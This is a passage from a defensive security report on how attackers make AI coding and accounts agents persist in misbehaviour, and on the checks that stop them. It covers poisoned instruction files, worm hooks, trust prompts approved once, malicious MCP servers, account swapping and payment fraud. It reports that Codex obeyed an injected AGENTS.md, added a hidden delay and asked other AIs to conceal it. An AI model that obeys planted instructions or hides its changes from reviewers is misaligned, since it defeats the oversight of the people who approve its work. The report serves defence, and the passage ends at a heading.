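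OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the risk from downloaded instruction files, although Weizman and Samet argue that the companies have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Windows and macOS already label files that a browser has downloaded, and an agent could ask before following an instruction file with that label. It could also refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted project. Neither change would alter how instruction files work in ordinary projects.

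### NVIDIA's malicious dependency

Most software relies on dependencies, packages of other people's code that run with it, and these can also write the instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a test of this. The company's security testers wrote a malicious Go library and added it to a tiny program that printed a greeting. They then asked Codex, working in an isolated online environment, to change the greeting.

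When Codex built the program, the library ran and checked whether it was inside Codex's environment. Only if it was, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention it. Codex complied. It also left a comment in the code asking other AI systems not to mention the delay, and the automatic summary of the change omitted the delay.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how the attack went beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the list of changed lines. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing AI services made possible, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be running code.

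OpenAI is mostly right about the test as NVIDIA ran it. The library could have edited the program directly, and a reviewer reading the changed lines would have seen the delay either way. The test also didn't show much persistence, because each task began in a new environment and the file would probably have disappeared unless the library wrote it again.

OpenAI's reasoning is weaker where the agent can do more than the dependency. NVIDIA ran the test with the agent's internet access off, so the library presumably couldn't have sent anything out or called a model of its own. Codex could still propose a change to the project, and it described that change to the people who would approve it. A confined library could do far more through an agent with access to a company's mail or databases. In its exchange with OpenAI, NVIDIA also raised the agent's ability to adapt an attack to the project it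 is working on, whereas a library's author has to guess in advance what the code will look like.

Persistence helps an attacker most on a developer's own computer, where files stay between sessions. A developer who removes the malicious dependency may leave the instruction file behind, and the agent will keep following it. If a colleague commits the file to the shared project, it reaches machines that never ran the dependency.

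eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, a report on that August's security conference, describes a lasting injection into Codex through AGENTS.md files that an attacker could write to in automated workflows. In response, OpenAI tightened its own workflows, and it now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. But Weizman and Samet's tests two months later suggest that Codex itself still follows the file readily.

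### Worms that use the agent to come back

Criminals have already used agent settings to make malware persist. In May 2026, a self-spreading worm called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 npm packages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it added a start-up hook to Claude Code's project settings and a similar task to the settings of the code editor VS Code. Each time the developer opened the project, the hook ran the credential-stealing code again and looked for other projects to infect. Clearing the agent's conversation history or switching to another model would not have stopped this.

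The worm did all this with ordinary code, without needing to persuade a model. It is still relevant to OpenAI's argument, because the attackers already had the access that a malicious dependency gives and evidently still thought the agent's settings worth changing. The hook gave them another chance to steal the developer's credentials after the package had run.

A related worm, Miasma, spread without using packages in part of its June 2026 campaign. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that an attacker pushed a commit, a saved change to a project's code, to five projects on GitHub. The commit was titled as a routine dependency update but added no dependencies. It added a 4.3 MB program and configured five developer tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, to run the program. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven settings files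 that the worm used this way, some of which belong to older package-management tools. JFrog (2026), another security firm, found the same malware family in 96 hijacked versions of Red Hat's packages.

Miasma could also have infected developers who don't use Claude Code, through the editor or a package manager. Files that run commands when someone opens a folder existed before coding agents, but the agents have added several more, in a place where reviewers may not look.

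### Approving once and accepting every later version

Agents ask once whether to trust a folder, but the files in a shared project keep changing. In February 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported to three companies that their agents never ask again. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes an attack in which a developer approves a harmless project, and months later somebody with write access changes an MCP server's command but keeps the server's name. The next time the developer downloads the latest code and opens the agent, the new command runs. Mindgard found nine more routes of the same kind in Claude Code alone.

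| Agent or editor | What the user approves at first | What happens when project settings later change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The folder, after a warning about commands it may run | No new question |
| Codex | The folder, which also switches on its settings and hooks | No new question |
| Gemini CLI | The folder, with its MCP servers listed | No new question |
| Cursor | Each MCP server | Asks again |
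| VS Code | Each MCP server | Asks again |

Cursor once behaved like the first three, tying approval to a server's name without checking the command behind it. Check Point reported this as a flaw, CVE-2025-54136, and Cursor fixed it within 13 days.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed Mindgard's reports without a fix. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting whatever it contains from then on, and that users should rely on code review. OpenAI added that asking people repeatedly would tire them into approving everything. Google called the behaviour intended.

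Mindgard answers that the on-screen question doesn't state that it covers every future change by every future colleague. It also argues that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a 40-file change, and that these settings change so seldom that most users would see no extra questions in an ordinary week. The last point is strongest for hooks and MCP servers, which teams set up once and leave alone, and weaker for instruction files, which a busy team may edit every few days. A sensible compromise would be to ask again only when a change can start a program or redirect the agent's traffic.

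OpenAI appears to have partly addressed the problem despite closing the report. Mindgard listed the model provider and the command that sends notifications among the settings a project file could influence in Codex. OpenAI's documentation now lists both among the settings that Codex ignores in project files.

#### Skills

A user approves a skill once, when installing it, and the skill then has lasting authority without ever having to declare what it needs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with earlier ways of extending a model, such as ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI retired in 2024. Users switched on plugins for one conversation at a time, and each plugin could perform only the operations it had declared. In December 2025 researchers ran working ransomware through a skill, because the user's one approval also covered downloading code and changing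 files.

The scale of these attacks has grown quickly. A February 2026 campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Another, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted, and collected cloud credentials and login keys from developers' machines. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that gradual improvements alone can't repair the trust model. Their comparison gives some reason for optimism, though, because the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers but with the user's full rights in Claude Code, which has since gained its own isolation modes.

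#### When the first version is already malicious

Mindgard proposes storing a fingerprint of each file and asking the user again when the file changes, which helps only if the first version was safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study in which Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers, apparently those Ox had flagged, 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, and 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where outsiders can't inspect the code. If the publisher changes what one of these remote servers does, nothing changes on the user's disk, so a fingerprint would still match.

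Ox also found prompt injection and tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in a tool's description, in 22% of the flagged servers, while 16% ran code on installation. Among flagged skills, 26% contained such instructions and none ran code on installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of these text-based attacks.

### Campaigns from October to December 2026

In one large campaign that autumn, the attackers changed their files after publishing them. IT-Administrator's *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware* describes FakeGit, a network of at least 17,610 GitHub projects that the firm Apiiro uncovered, some of them posing as AI tools. The attackers altered almost 14,000 of them over 34 hours on 4 and 5 October. In a sample of 441, 97% of the edits changed only the page of installation instructions, and in 88% the new download link led to known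 malware. Someone who had checked one of these projects in September could have followed its instructions in October and downloaded something else.

In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported malicious servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, the servers launched one program that steals data and another that tampers with the clipboard, both before the agent made its first tool call. Requiring the user to approve each tool call would not have prevented this, because the harm came from starting the server.

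Text-only attacks have been less successful outside the laboratory. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University that placed malicious instructions in GitHub issues, where people report bugs. It reports an attack success rate of 79%, and AGENTS.md is among the targets. The 696 test cases all came from six original issues in two projects, which limits their variety.

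HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」*, a Japanese news summary, reports that the security firm Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, searched 145 million public items for such text and found hidden text addressed to AI systems in 2,281 of them. About two thirds came from developers leaving notes for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks. When the researchers replayed those 43 on five models, four never complied. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model of the kind that companies choose for sorting large numbers of issues, tried to carry out eight. The low count may partly reflect how new these attacks are, and the effects of a single success against an agent that can edit its own settings could last a long time.

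### Replaced credentials

Stealing a token lets an attacker act as the user. An attacker may also be able to change which account the agent is connected to, so that it keeps working normally but with the wrong account.

Agents often reach outside services through a remote MCP server, which keeps a record linking the user's session to their account on a service such as file storage. The link usually comes from OAuth, a standard login procedure in which the user agrees, the service sends back a short-lived code, and the software exchanges the code for a token. If the software doesn't check that the code belongs to the person who began the login, an attacker can get one person's code accepted in another person's login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists binding a victim's account to an identity the attacker controls as one of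 the attacker's goals. The attacker would not need to run a malicious server or break into the victim's computer.

If the attacker's session becomes linked to the victim's storage, the attacker can read the files there. The victim's agent can also become linked to the attacker's storage, in which case it saves the victim's files where the attacker can read them. The accounts agent might save invoices to "the company drive" for six months before anyone noticed that the real drive was empty. Every login would succeed, and the instructions and list of tools would look unchanged. Until then, the owner could detect the problem only by checking which account the agent was using, which agents seldom need to display.

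This second version doesn't involve stealing a token, so keeping tokens secret, as is usually advised, doesn't prevent it. Replacing the token may not help either if the owner renews the connection without noticing whose account it leads to.

Credential theft is better documented than credential alteration. ETN reports that Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found 428 that accidentally included a Claude Code settings file. About 33 of those files contained working keys for services such as npm or GitHub.

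In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to test their access to 61,764 projects and ran their program in more than 1,800 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). The program collected cloud passwords and tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor. On Amazon's cloud service, it rewrote a role's trust policy, which lists who may use the role, to accept any Amazon cloud account. On Microsoft's cloud service, it added credentials that let the compromised project sign in without a stored password.

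Both changes remain after the owner replaces every stolen token, so the owner has to find and delete each one separately. They give an attacker continued access to a cloud account, as an extra allowlist entry does with OpenClaw.

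## Verifying changes to settings and the requests that follow

Finance departments faced two-stage attacks before they had AI agents. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* (2020) describes one against a large government agency. Hackers got into a supplier's email account and asked the agency to update the supplier's contact details. The agency emailed the supplier's known address to confirm, and the hackers replied from that account to approve the change. They then asked the agency to change the supplier's bank account. Staff followed their procedure and phoned the number in the supplier record, which was now the hackers' number.

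The agency checked both requests, and the hackers answered both times. It mistakenly treated the contact change as minor because no money was involved. The Washington State Auditor's Office now recommends a second-factor approval for every contact change that arrives by email, and a log of those changes. Staff check the log when somebody asks to change a bank account. If it shows a recent contact change, they confirm the request in several other ways, such as calling a number from the supplier's website or speaking to someone else at the company.

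The wider fraud is known as business email compromise. FBI IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) puts exposed losses worldwide at $55.5 billion between October 2013 and December 2023. For 2025, the bureau's complaint centre lists losses of $3 billion, more than for any other type of crime except investment fraud. Neither figure shows how many of the frauds began with a changed contact.

The table shows how eight checks apply to the accounts agent. An attacker replaces the finance director's number on Monday and uses the new number to order a payment on Thursday.

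| Check | Does it stop the attack? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **When the setting changes** | | |
| Separate administrator authority | Yes, if the attacker simply asked the agent to edit the contact | The attacker has stolen an administrator's token |
| Second approver | Yes, if the approver reaches the real director | The approver uses a channel the attacker controls |
| Notice to the old number | Yes, if the director objects by Thursday | The attacker also controls the old number, or moves faster |
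| Waiting period | Only if it is longer than three days and someone uses it to check | Nobody looks during the wait |
| **When the request arrives** | | |
| Fixed identifier | No | The record now contains the attacker's identifier |
| Signed message | Yes, if the agent can't edit the director's stored key | The attacker replaces the key as well |
| Fresh login | Yes, if the director's login is separate from the contact record | The attacker has registered a login method of their own |
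| Call-back | Yes, if the number comes from somewhere the agent can't write | The caller takes the number from the altered record |

### Checks when a setting changes

The simplest check is to let only an administrator edit contacts, using a login the agent doesn't have. An attacker then can't change them by asking the agent. OpenClaw's scopes separate administrator permissions from others, but chat commands that skipped the scope check have repeatedly let people bypass this separation.

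Public bodies also divide the work between people. *Payment diversion fraud* (2026), the NHS Counter Fraud Authority's guide for finance staff in Britain's health service, recommends segregating duties in payment systems so that no one person can control a payment from start to finish. The authority's earlier guide, *Mandate fraud* (2022), calls for a director or deputy director of finance to authorise every change of bank details. At the accounts agent's company, the attacker is impersonating the director. The director therefore can't be the only approver of a change to the director's own record, and the other approver has to reach the director without using the new number.

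#### What NIST requires for a new login method

Changing a phone number in an agent's contacts is much like adding a login method to an online account, because both determine whom the system will recognise later. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), SP 800-63B-4, gives detailed rules for login methods on US government systems. These rules translate fairly well to agents' contact lists, though NIST did not write them for that purpose.

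NIST grades logins by authentication assurance level, from AAL1, which a password alone can meet, up to AAL3. Before an account gains a new login method, the user must log in at a level set by this rule:

required level = min(highest level the account can reach now, highest level at which the new method will be used)

If an account already has a password and a stronger method at AAL2, someone who knows only the password cannot add another AAL2 method. If the account has only a password, its current maximum is AAL1, so the password is enough to add a much stronger method.

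Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, objects to that last case because an attacker who has stolen the password can register their own strong login method and then look like a carefully authenticated user. Sakimura suggests that the service could require a login at least as strong as the new method, repeat the original identity check, or mark the new method as no stronger than the session that added it.

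An agent could usefully mark a new contact method with the level of trust it carries. A number supplied in an ordinary chat could carry only chat-level trust, enough to ask when an invoice is due but not to order a payment. The director could then change phones on Monday without waiting for anybody, but a payment ordered from the new number on Thursday would still fail.

#### Notice to the old contact, and time to act on it

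NIST also requires services to send a notice whenever an account gains a login method, using a mechanism independent of the transaction that added it. The service must support at least two notification addresses for each account, write to all of them (with exceptions for postal addresses), and explain what to do if the recipient didn't make the change. Sakimura accepts that this partly answers the objection. These notices would probably have helped the agency in Washington, which asked for confirmation at a single address that the hackers controlled.

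Stampli's *Finance Index*, published by a company that sells invoice software, recommends notifying the previous contact because a fraudster may have changed the contact before making a request. For the accounts agent, the software should read the old number before overwriting it and send the notice itself, because an attacker can ask the model not to notify the director.

A message to the new number proves much less. NIST requires a confirmation code before an account accepts a new recovery address, but the code shows only that the requester can read messages sent there. The attacker in the Monday example owns the new phone, so they would pass this check.

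The director also needs time to respond, which the one-click attack on OpenClaw would not have allowed. A hold on the new setting provides that time, but it is not obvious how long the hold should last. A reader of IOFM's *Vendor Banking Change* (2025), an advice page for accounts staff, asked whether 30 days was an appropriate safeguard after a supplier changes banks. A 30-day hold would certainly last past Thursday, but it could also leave an honest supplier unpaid for a month.

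A waiting period can also cover only some requests. The new number could work for conversation immediately, while payments ordered from it wait a week or need confirmation through another channel. The Washington log is similar for bank changes, adding work only when a contact has changed recently. Both methods fail if the attacker can alter the date of the last change, so the software has to store that date where the agent can't change it.

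### Checks when a request arrives

A fixed user ID doesn't help on Thursday, because the ID on file is the attacker's own. A signed message gives stronger protection. The director's phone signs each message with a private key, and the payment software checks the signature against the matching public key. Only a holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, and replacing a phone number doesn't give the attacker that key. But if the public key is in the same contact record, the attacker can replace both with one edit, and the software will then accept the attacker's signature as valid.

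The same applies to a fresh login before a risky action. It works if the director logs in to a company system that the agent can't change and that protects the registration of new login methods. Otherwise the attacker can register a login method first, as Sakimura describes.

#### The number to call

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester doesn't control. The FBI recommends using a secondary channel to verify any change in account information. The Washington agency did use a secondary channel, the telephone, so the advice also needs to specify where the phone number should come from.

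The NHS Counter Fraud Authority says staff should use contact details already on file, never those in the request, and should check that the details on file haven't recently changed, because a fraudster may have altered them in preparation. Staff should also compare them with another source, such as the supplier's official website.

An operator could apply this by keeping the director's number in a staff directory that the agent can read but not edit. On Thursday a colleague, or the payment software, would call the director at that number instead of relying on an incoming call. According to the NHS guidance, criminals now clone voices and make fake video of executives, so an incoming call that sounds like the director proves little.

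The guidance also recommends Confirmation of Payee, in which the bank checks in real time that the name on an account matches the intended recipient. This would catch a false bank account entered under a genuine supplier's name, but not an attacker's order to pay a new supplier whose account really is in that supplier's name.

### What developers tell models about authority

Many developers try to get the model to do the checking. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's security testers on a range of agents. The defence they met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging the first one's inputs or outputs. The testers often claimed to be administrators or to be debugging the agent, and it regularly complied, though NVIDIA gives no success rates. One agent wrote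 and ran a program that gave them remote access. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that if another AI agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. It also says Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information, be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, and never assume that a channel of information is fully secure. Channels only Claude can write to are usually safer than those that operators or users can write to, though how safe they are depends on how easily others could tamper with them.

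This guidance would help if a second agent told the accounts agent that the director had approved a payment. It helps less on Thursday, when the order seems to come straight from the director. A careful model might still look for other evidence, but if it checks the contact record, it will find the attacker's number there, which will seem to confirm the order.

A model can weigh only the information it receives. The software could show it that the director's number changed three days ago, so that it could apply the guidance. The model would still decide how to act on that warning. The instruction to seek the owner's approval before saving changes also left the decision to the model, and it blocked most legitimate updates along with the attacks.

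NVIDIA concludes that the first line of defence should be fixed controls outside the model. These controls check each proposed action against a rule, so a persuasive message has no effect on them.

### Checking payment details outside the model

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common software for building agents includes such a control. Developers typically choose which tools an agent can use, such as one that issues refunds, and this is called capability gating. Deciding whether the agent may refund a particular amount to a particular account requires a separate check, which Mellafe Zuvic calls per-call authorisation.

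The audit covered the public source code of LangChain (and its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values the model supplies against a policy before the tool runs. Developers can add that check themselves. Stripe also lets them restrict what a key can do, but those restrictions don't determine which customer or amount is right for a particular transaction.

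The payout test used LangChain with a mock shop. Mellafe Zuvic supplied a fixed model output that proposed changing the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran the tool and changed the account. A similar test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. The Stripe finding comes from reading the code. Because the model's output was fixed, the test measures what the software does after a model has been misled, not how often models are misled.

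A companion benchmark by the same author included attacks that presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. In those trials, 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Individual models varied widely within both groups.

Changing a payout account is itself a planting stage, since the theft happens when the next payout goes through. The remedy, called ScopeGate, is a small program that inspects each tool call in order:

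1. Is this tool in the operator's policy?
2. Are the account, customer or other restricted values on the approved list?
3. Is the amount a real number between zero and the limit?
4. If the action needs one, is there a key that prevents the same request from running twice?
5. If any check fails, or the program hits an error, refuse.

The same payout change failed at the second step. ScopeGate also refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set, which included look-alike characters in account names and malformed amounts. An earlier version had allowed an amount set to "not a number", a special value that never counts as greater than a limit. In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and none succeeded.

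These results mostly show that the program compares values correctly. They are weaker evidence of how often it wrongly refuses honest users, because the main test of wrongful refusals included only ten legitimate calls. ScopeGate allowed all ten, but a program that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about one time in 18.

ScopeGate would stop Thursday's payment to an unlisted account even though the agent treats the order as the director's, because the list of approved accounts doesn't depend on who is asking. But Mellafe Zuvic requires that nothing in the list come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the list stay fixed for the whole conversation. An accounts agent that maintains its own supplier records doesn't meet the first requirement. An attacker could get it to add an account on Monday, and Thursday's check would find the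 account on the list and approve the payment.

#### Tying each payment to evidence

A fixed list is awkward when the agent must find the recipient as it works, for instance by reading an invoice. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, address this by deciding in advance which sources may supply each detail. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model turns the user's request into a contract, and ordinary code checks that the contract is consistent. It has four parts:

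- Permissions list the operations allowed, their targets and how often each may run.
- Obligations list the steps the task requires and their order.
- Evidence rules specify where each recipient, account or amount must come from.
- Completion conditions describe what must be true before the task counts as done.

If the director asks the agent to pay an invoice, the contract can allow one payment and require its recipient and amount to come from that invoice. A web page that contains a different account number then cannot redirect the payment, even if it misleads the model.

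When the agent proposes a payment, code outside the model applies a rule that can be written as

allow if (not H) and M and O and P and B

H means the message or other content contains high-risk material from an untrusted source. M means the contract permits the action, O means a current step requires it, P means every recipient, account and amount has admissible evidence, and B means the permitted number of calls isn't used up. If only P fails, the agent can look for the missing evidence. If H is true, the payment waits until the user logs in again, sees its exact details and approves it. The approval works once, expires soon and covers only those details. In all other cases the code refuses the action.

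After an approved payment, the software compares what the tool did with what the software had authorised. This catches a payment that failed or went through with altered details.

Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant on two public collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table gives results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Measure | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, TraceGrant | Agent Security Bench, no defence | Agent Security Bench, TraceGrant |
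|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 9.64% | 0% | 85.00% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 73.10% | 77.32% | 42.00% | 83.00% |
| Tasks completed without attack | 85.28% | 80.71% | 84.00% | 80.50% |

The tests used 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 400 from Agent Security Bench. None succeeded with three other models either. On AgentDojo, the agent resisted nine in ten attacks even without the defence, so the zero success rate there is weaker evidence that the defence works. A separate test sent 82 unauthorised actions directly to the checking code, which rejected them all. With the checks on individual actions switched off, the system rejected only 11.4%.

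The contract could be a vulnerability because a model writes it. Liao and colleagues compared 97 generated contracts with human-written ones for the same requests. Five were stricter than necessary, and none allowed more than the human version.

### When the evidence is false

TraceGrant's security guarantee assumes, among other things, that the evidence fields are authentic. Liao and colleagues attacked the system in 100 high-risk cases, using full knowledge of its design. Two attacks succeeded, both through documents the agent was supposed to read.

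In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker had changed the account number and amount in the bill's file. The values passed the check because they came from the file specified in the contract. The agent paid the attacker, and the software correctly confirmed that the payment matched its authorisation.

In the other, an attacker altered a landlord's notice about a change in rent, and the agent updated the scheduled payment with a new amount and a new recipient. The contract required evidence for the payment's number and amount but not for the recipient, an optional field, so every later rent payment would have gone to the attacker.

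The 2% success rate is a poor measure of the danger from a poisoned record, because only 23 of the 100 attacks tried to poison the evidence source. The rest mainly tried to defeat other parts of the system. A company whose supplier file already contains a false account number is in the same position as the first victim.

The accounts agent could lose money in two ways even if TraceGrant runs as designed. The real director could order a payment and the agent could take the bank details from a planted entry, which TraceGrant treats as admissible evidence. Or Thursday's attacker could order the payment. Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot modify the trusted user's request, but after Monday's edit the attacker writes that request. The contract would then record what the attacker wants, and an account number in the message would count as coming from the user.

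Liao and colleagues suggest authenticating individual fields, comparing sources, and asking the user to confirm critical changes. Comparing a bill's account number with the one used for the last payment would have exposed the fraud, unless the attacker could also edit the payment history.

#### Contacts as a trusted source

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) learns what normal work looks like from an agent's past runs. A classifier evaluates each action based on the sequence of steps and where each value came from. In unclear cases, the system checks the values against an allowlist of those seen in earlier legitimate runs. If the case is still unclear, a language model compares the action with the user's request.

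On AgentDojo and a similar collection, AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but its rules and allowlist were built from the same runs used in the test. On runs not used to build them, the rule-based version blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%, which is a fairer guide to performance on new work.

Sequeira and Iqbal assume that the agent's system prompt, surrounding software, tools, underlying model and user are trustworthy, although they allow that outside text may mislead the model during a run. Tampering with settings breaks the assumptions about the system prompt and the user. They also treat the email client's contact list as a trusted source, unlike emails and attachments, because the client manages it internally.

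That is a sensible choice against a malicious email, but it helps the attacker once somebody has edited the list. One of Agent-Sentry's rules counts it as a sign of legitimacy when a sensitive value appears word for word in a trusted source, so an attacker's address in the contacts would satisfy the rule. If another layer passed the case to the language model, the model would compare the action with a request that the attacker may have written. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge a similar limit for documents, where a fake invoice that closely resembles a real one may get through.

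*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 defences and finds that none covers everything an agent needs. Most defences for general agents assume that tools are trustworthy, which is unsafe where users install skills written by strangers. One of the four properties the paper requires is that every action can be traced to an instruction from an authenticated user. This is a reasonable standard, but it depends heavily on the authentication record being correct. Thursday's payment can be traced to the person the agent has on record as the finance director, and an auditor who used the same record would also wrongly conclude that the instruction came from the director.

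An operator can avoid this circularity by making sure at least one check doesn't depend on records the agent can change. A payee list that a person maintains in the bank's own system would work, as would a call to a number in the staff directory.

### Delays and approval by habit

The automatic checks add only seconds to a task. With TraceGrant, the average AgentDojo task took 30.2 seconds instead of 22.9 and used 37% more tokens, the units of text by which model companies charge. Wrongly blocked work is a bigger problem. Agents using TraceGrant completed about five fewer tasks in every hundred when there was no attack. An agent doing 100 legitimate tasks a day would have about 13 of them blocked at the rate measured for Agent-Sentry's rule-based version on held-back runs.

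In ordinary use, some of those cases would go to a person. The two benchmarks had nobody to answer TraceGrant's requests for a fresh login, so those actions stayed blocked. None of the tests of ScopeGate, TraceGrant or Agent-Sentry measured how often people in a working office would face such requests, or how carefully they would read them. OpenAI has objected that repeated trust questions tire people into approving everything, and the same objection applies here.

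The objection is much stronger for payments than for contacts. An accounts agent might pay 400 invoices a month and change four supplier records. Asking a person to confirm every payment would produce 400 prompts, nearly all for legitimate payments, and the colleague answering them would soon stop reading them. Confirming the four record changes would take only a few phone calls. The operator can then reserve payment prompts for amounts above a limit, new recipients, and orders from a contact whose details changed recently.

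The approval prompt should also show the old and new phone numbers, who asked for the change and how the request arrived, so that the approver can check them. A prompt that asks only "Update contact for finance director?" is easy to approve without checking. The approval button should not work until the approver has phoned the old number.

The NHS Counter Fraud Authority warns that fraudsters favour busy periods, such as the financial year-end and the summer holidays, and press staff to act urgently. It suggests that NHS bodies test their finance teams with fictitious requests to change a supplier's bank details. An operator could run a similar test by asking the accounts agent to change the director's number and checking whether the approver makes the verification call before approving the change.

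## Locking, monitoring and restoring settings files

An approval step protects the accounts agent's contacts only if every change has to go through it. The contacts are stored in a file, and an agent that can run commands can often edit that file directly, bypassing the software that asks a colleague to approve changes. The operating system carries out every write, whichever route the agent takes, so an operator can also use it to lock the file, raise an alarm when the file changes, or keep a backup.

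By default, agents' own files have little protection of this kind. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, found that agents save notes without any check, that every task can read every note, and that later sessions load the notes as instructions.

### Hostile and legitimate writes can look identical

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much Linux's existing protections can do against an attacker who has no login to the machine. The attacker plants text in something the agent reads, which misleads the agent into editing its own memory, instruction files or configuration from its own account.

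Agents also have good reasons to edit these files. Suppose the attacker gets the accounts agent to replace the finance director's phone number, and a month later the real director buys a new phone and asks the agent to update the number. Both times, the agent's account replaces a number in the contacts file with another of the same length.

Chen and colleagues express this as a formal condition. For a settings file R, let L(R) be the set of legitimate writes and A(R) the set of writes that an attacker causes. Let π(x) be everything that a particular rule or detector can see about a write x, such as the account, the file, the kind of operation and the change in size. The rule fails if

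there is some a in A(R) and some ℓ in L(R) such that π(a) = π(ℓ)

At least one hostile write matches some legitimate write in everything the rule checks. The rule must therefore allow both or refuse both, however carefully it was designed.

Some attacks might not resemble anything the agent normally does, such as deleting the whole contacts file. A checker with a record of who requested the change would also have more information than the operating system, and could perhaps distinguish Monday's request from the director's. Checking the new contents would help less here, because one phone number looks much like another.

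### What the researchers tested

Chen and colleagues sorted the attacks into 23 types of change, based on what is changed, how and by how much. The target is memory, an instruction file or the configuration. The agent can overwrite it, add to it, delete it or remove the permission to read it. Removing read permission matters because some agent software keeps running without a rules file it can't open. Changes range in size from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer, which is enough to alter a digit or switch a setting off.

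The agent ran on a pared-down version of OpenClaw. In 35 of the 55 attack runs, planted text in a chat message, a file or a tool's output led the model to change its settings. In the other 20, which cover operations such as deleting a file or changing its permissions, the researchers made the change themselves from the agent's account. The study therefore starts from an agent that an attacker has already misled, and its figures don't measure how often attackers succeed in misleading one.

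The researchers compared these with 60 normal runs covering coding, research questions, operations and general assistance. The agent changed a settings file in 32 of the 60. The researchers used another 176 normal runs to train the detectors. The 60 runs are three repeats of 20 scenarios, so the rates for normal work are less precise than they would be with 60 different scenarios.

### File locks

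The simplest way to lock a file is to mark it read-only. Chen and colleagues tested this lock and four stronger ones on MEMORY.md against six ways of changing or removing the file.

| Protection | Operations it stopped | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file that the agent owns | Overwrite, append, truncate | Replace it, delete it, or restore write permission and then edit it |
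| Read-only file that the administrator owns | Overwrite, append, truncate, restore write permission | Replace it or delete it |
| Immutable flag | All six | Nothing |
| AppArmor | All six | Nothing |
| Landlock | All six | Nothing |

The read-only files failed because, on Linux, permission to replace or delete a file depends on the folder that contains it. An agent that can write to the folder can create a new file and rename it over the locked one. The immutable flag blocks this by making the file unchangeable until an administrator removes the flag. AppArmor and Landlock are parts of Linux that restrict what a program may do to particular files.

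The three complete locks also refused an update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same account and used the same operation as the attack, as the formal condition describes. The locks are therefore a poor fit for memory, which the agent has to update, but they suit a file that changes a few times a month. In the accounts example, an administrator could own the contacts file and set the immutable flag on it, and the agent could still read every number in it. Monday's edit would then fail even if the attacker had convinced the model to make it.

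The test covered six operations on one file, and there are other ways to change a locked file. For example, a program that opened the file for writing before it was locked may still be able to write to it. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, addresses this. According to NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, a preview of its documentation from August 2026, the lock replaces each protected file with a fresh copy, so a program that still has the old one open can no longer change the settings. The lock also gives the administrator ownership of the folders, which prevents programs from getting around it by renaming.

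NemoClaw leaves the configuration writable until an operator locks it. NVIDIA recommends the lock for assistants that run all the time and handle sensitive work, and considers the writable default appropriate for development. According to the documentation, NemoClaw applies Landlock's rules only on Linux kernels that support them (version 5.13 or later) and silently skips them on older ones. An operator who relies on Landlock should test a forbidden write on the machine itself.

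### Integrity checkers and other alarms

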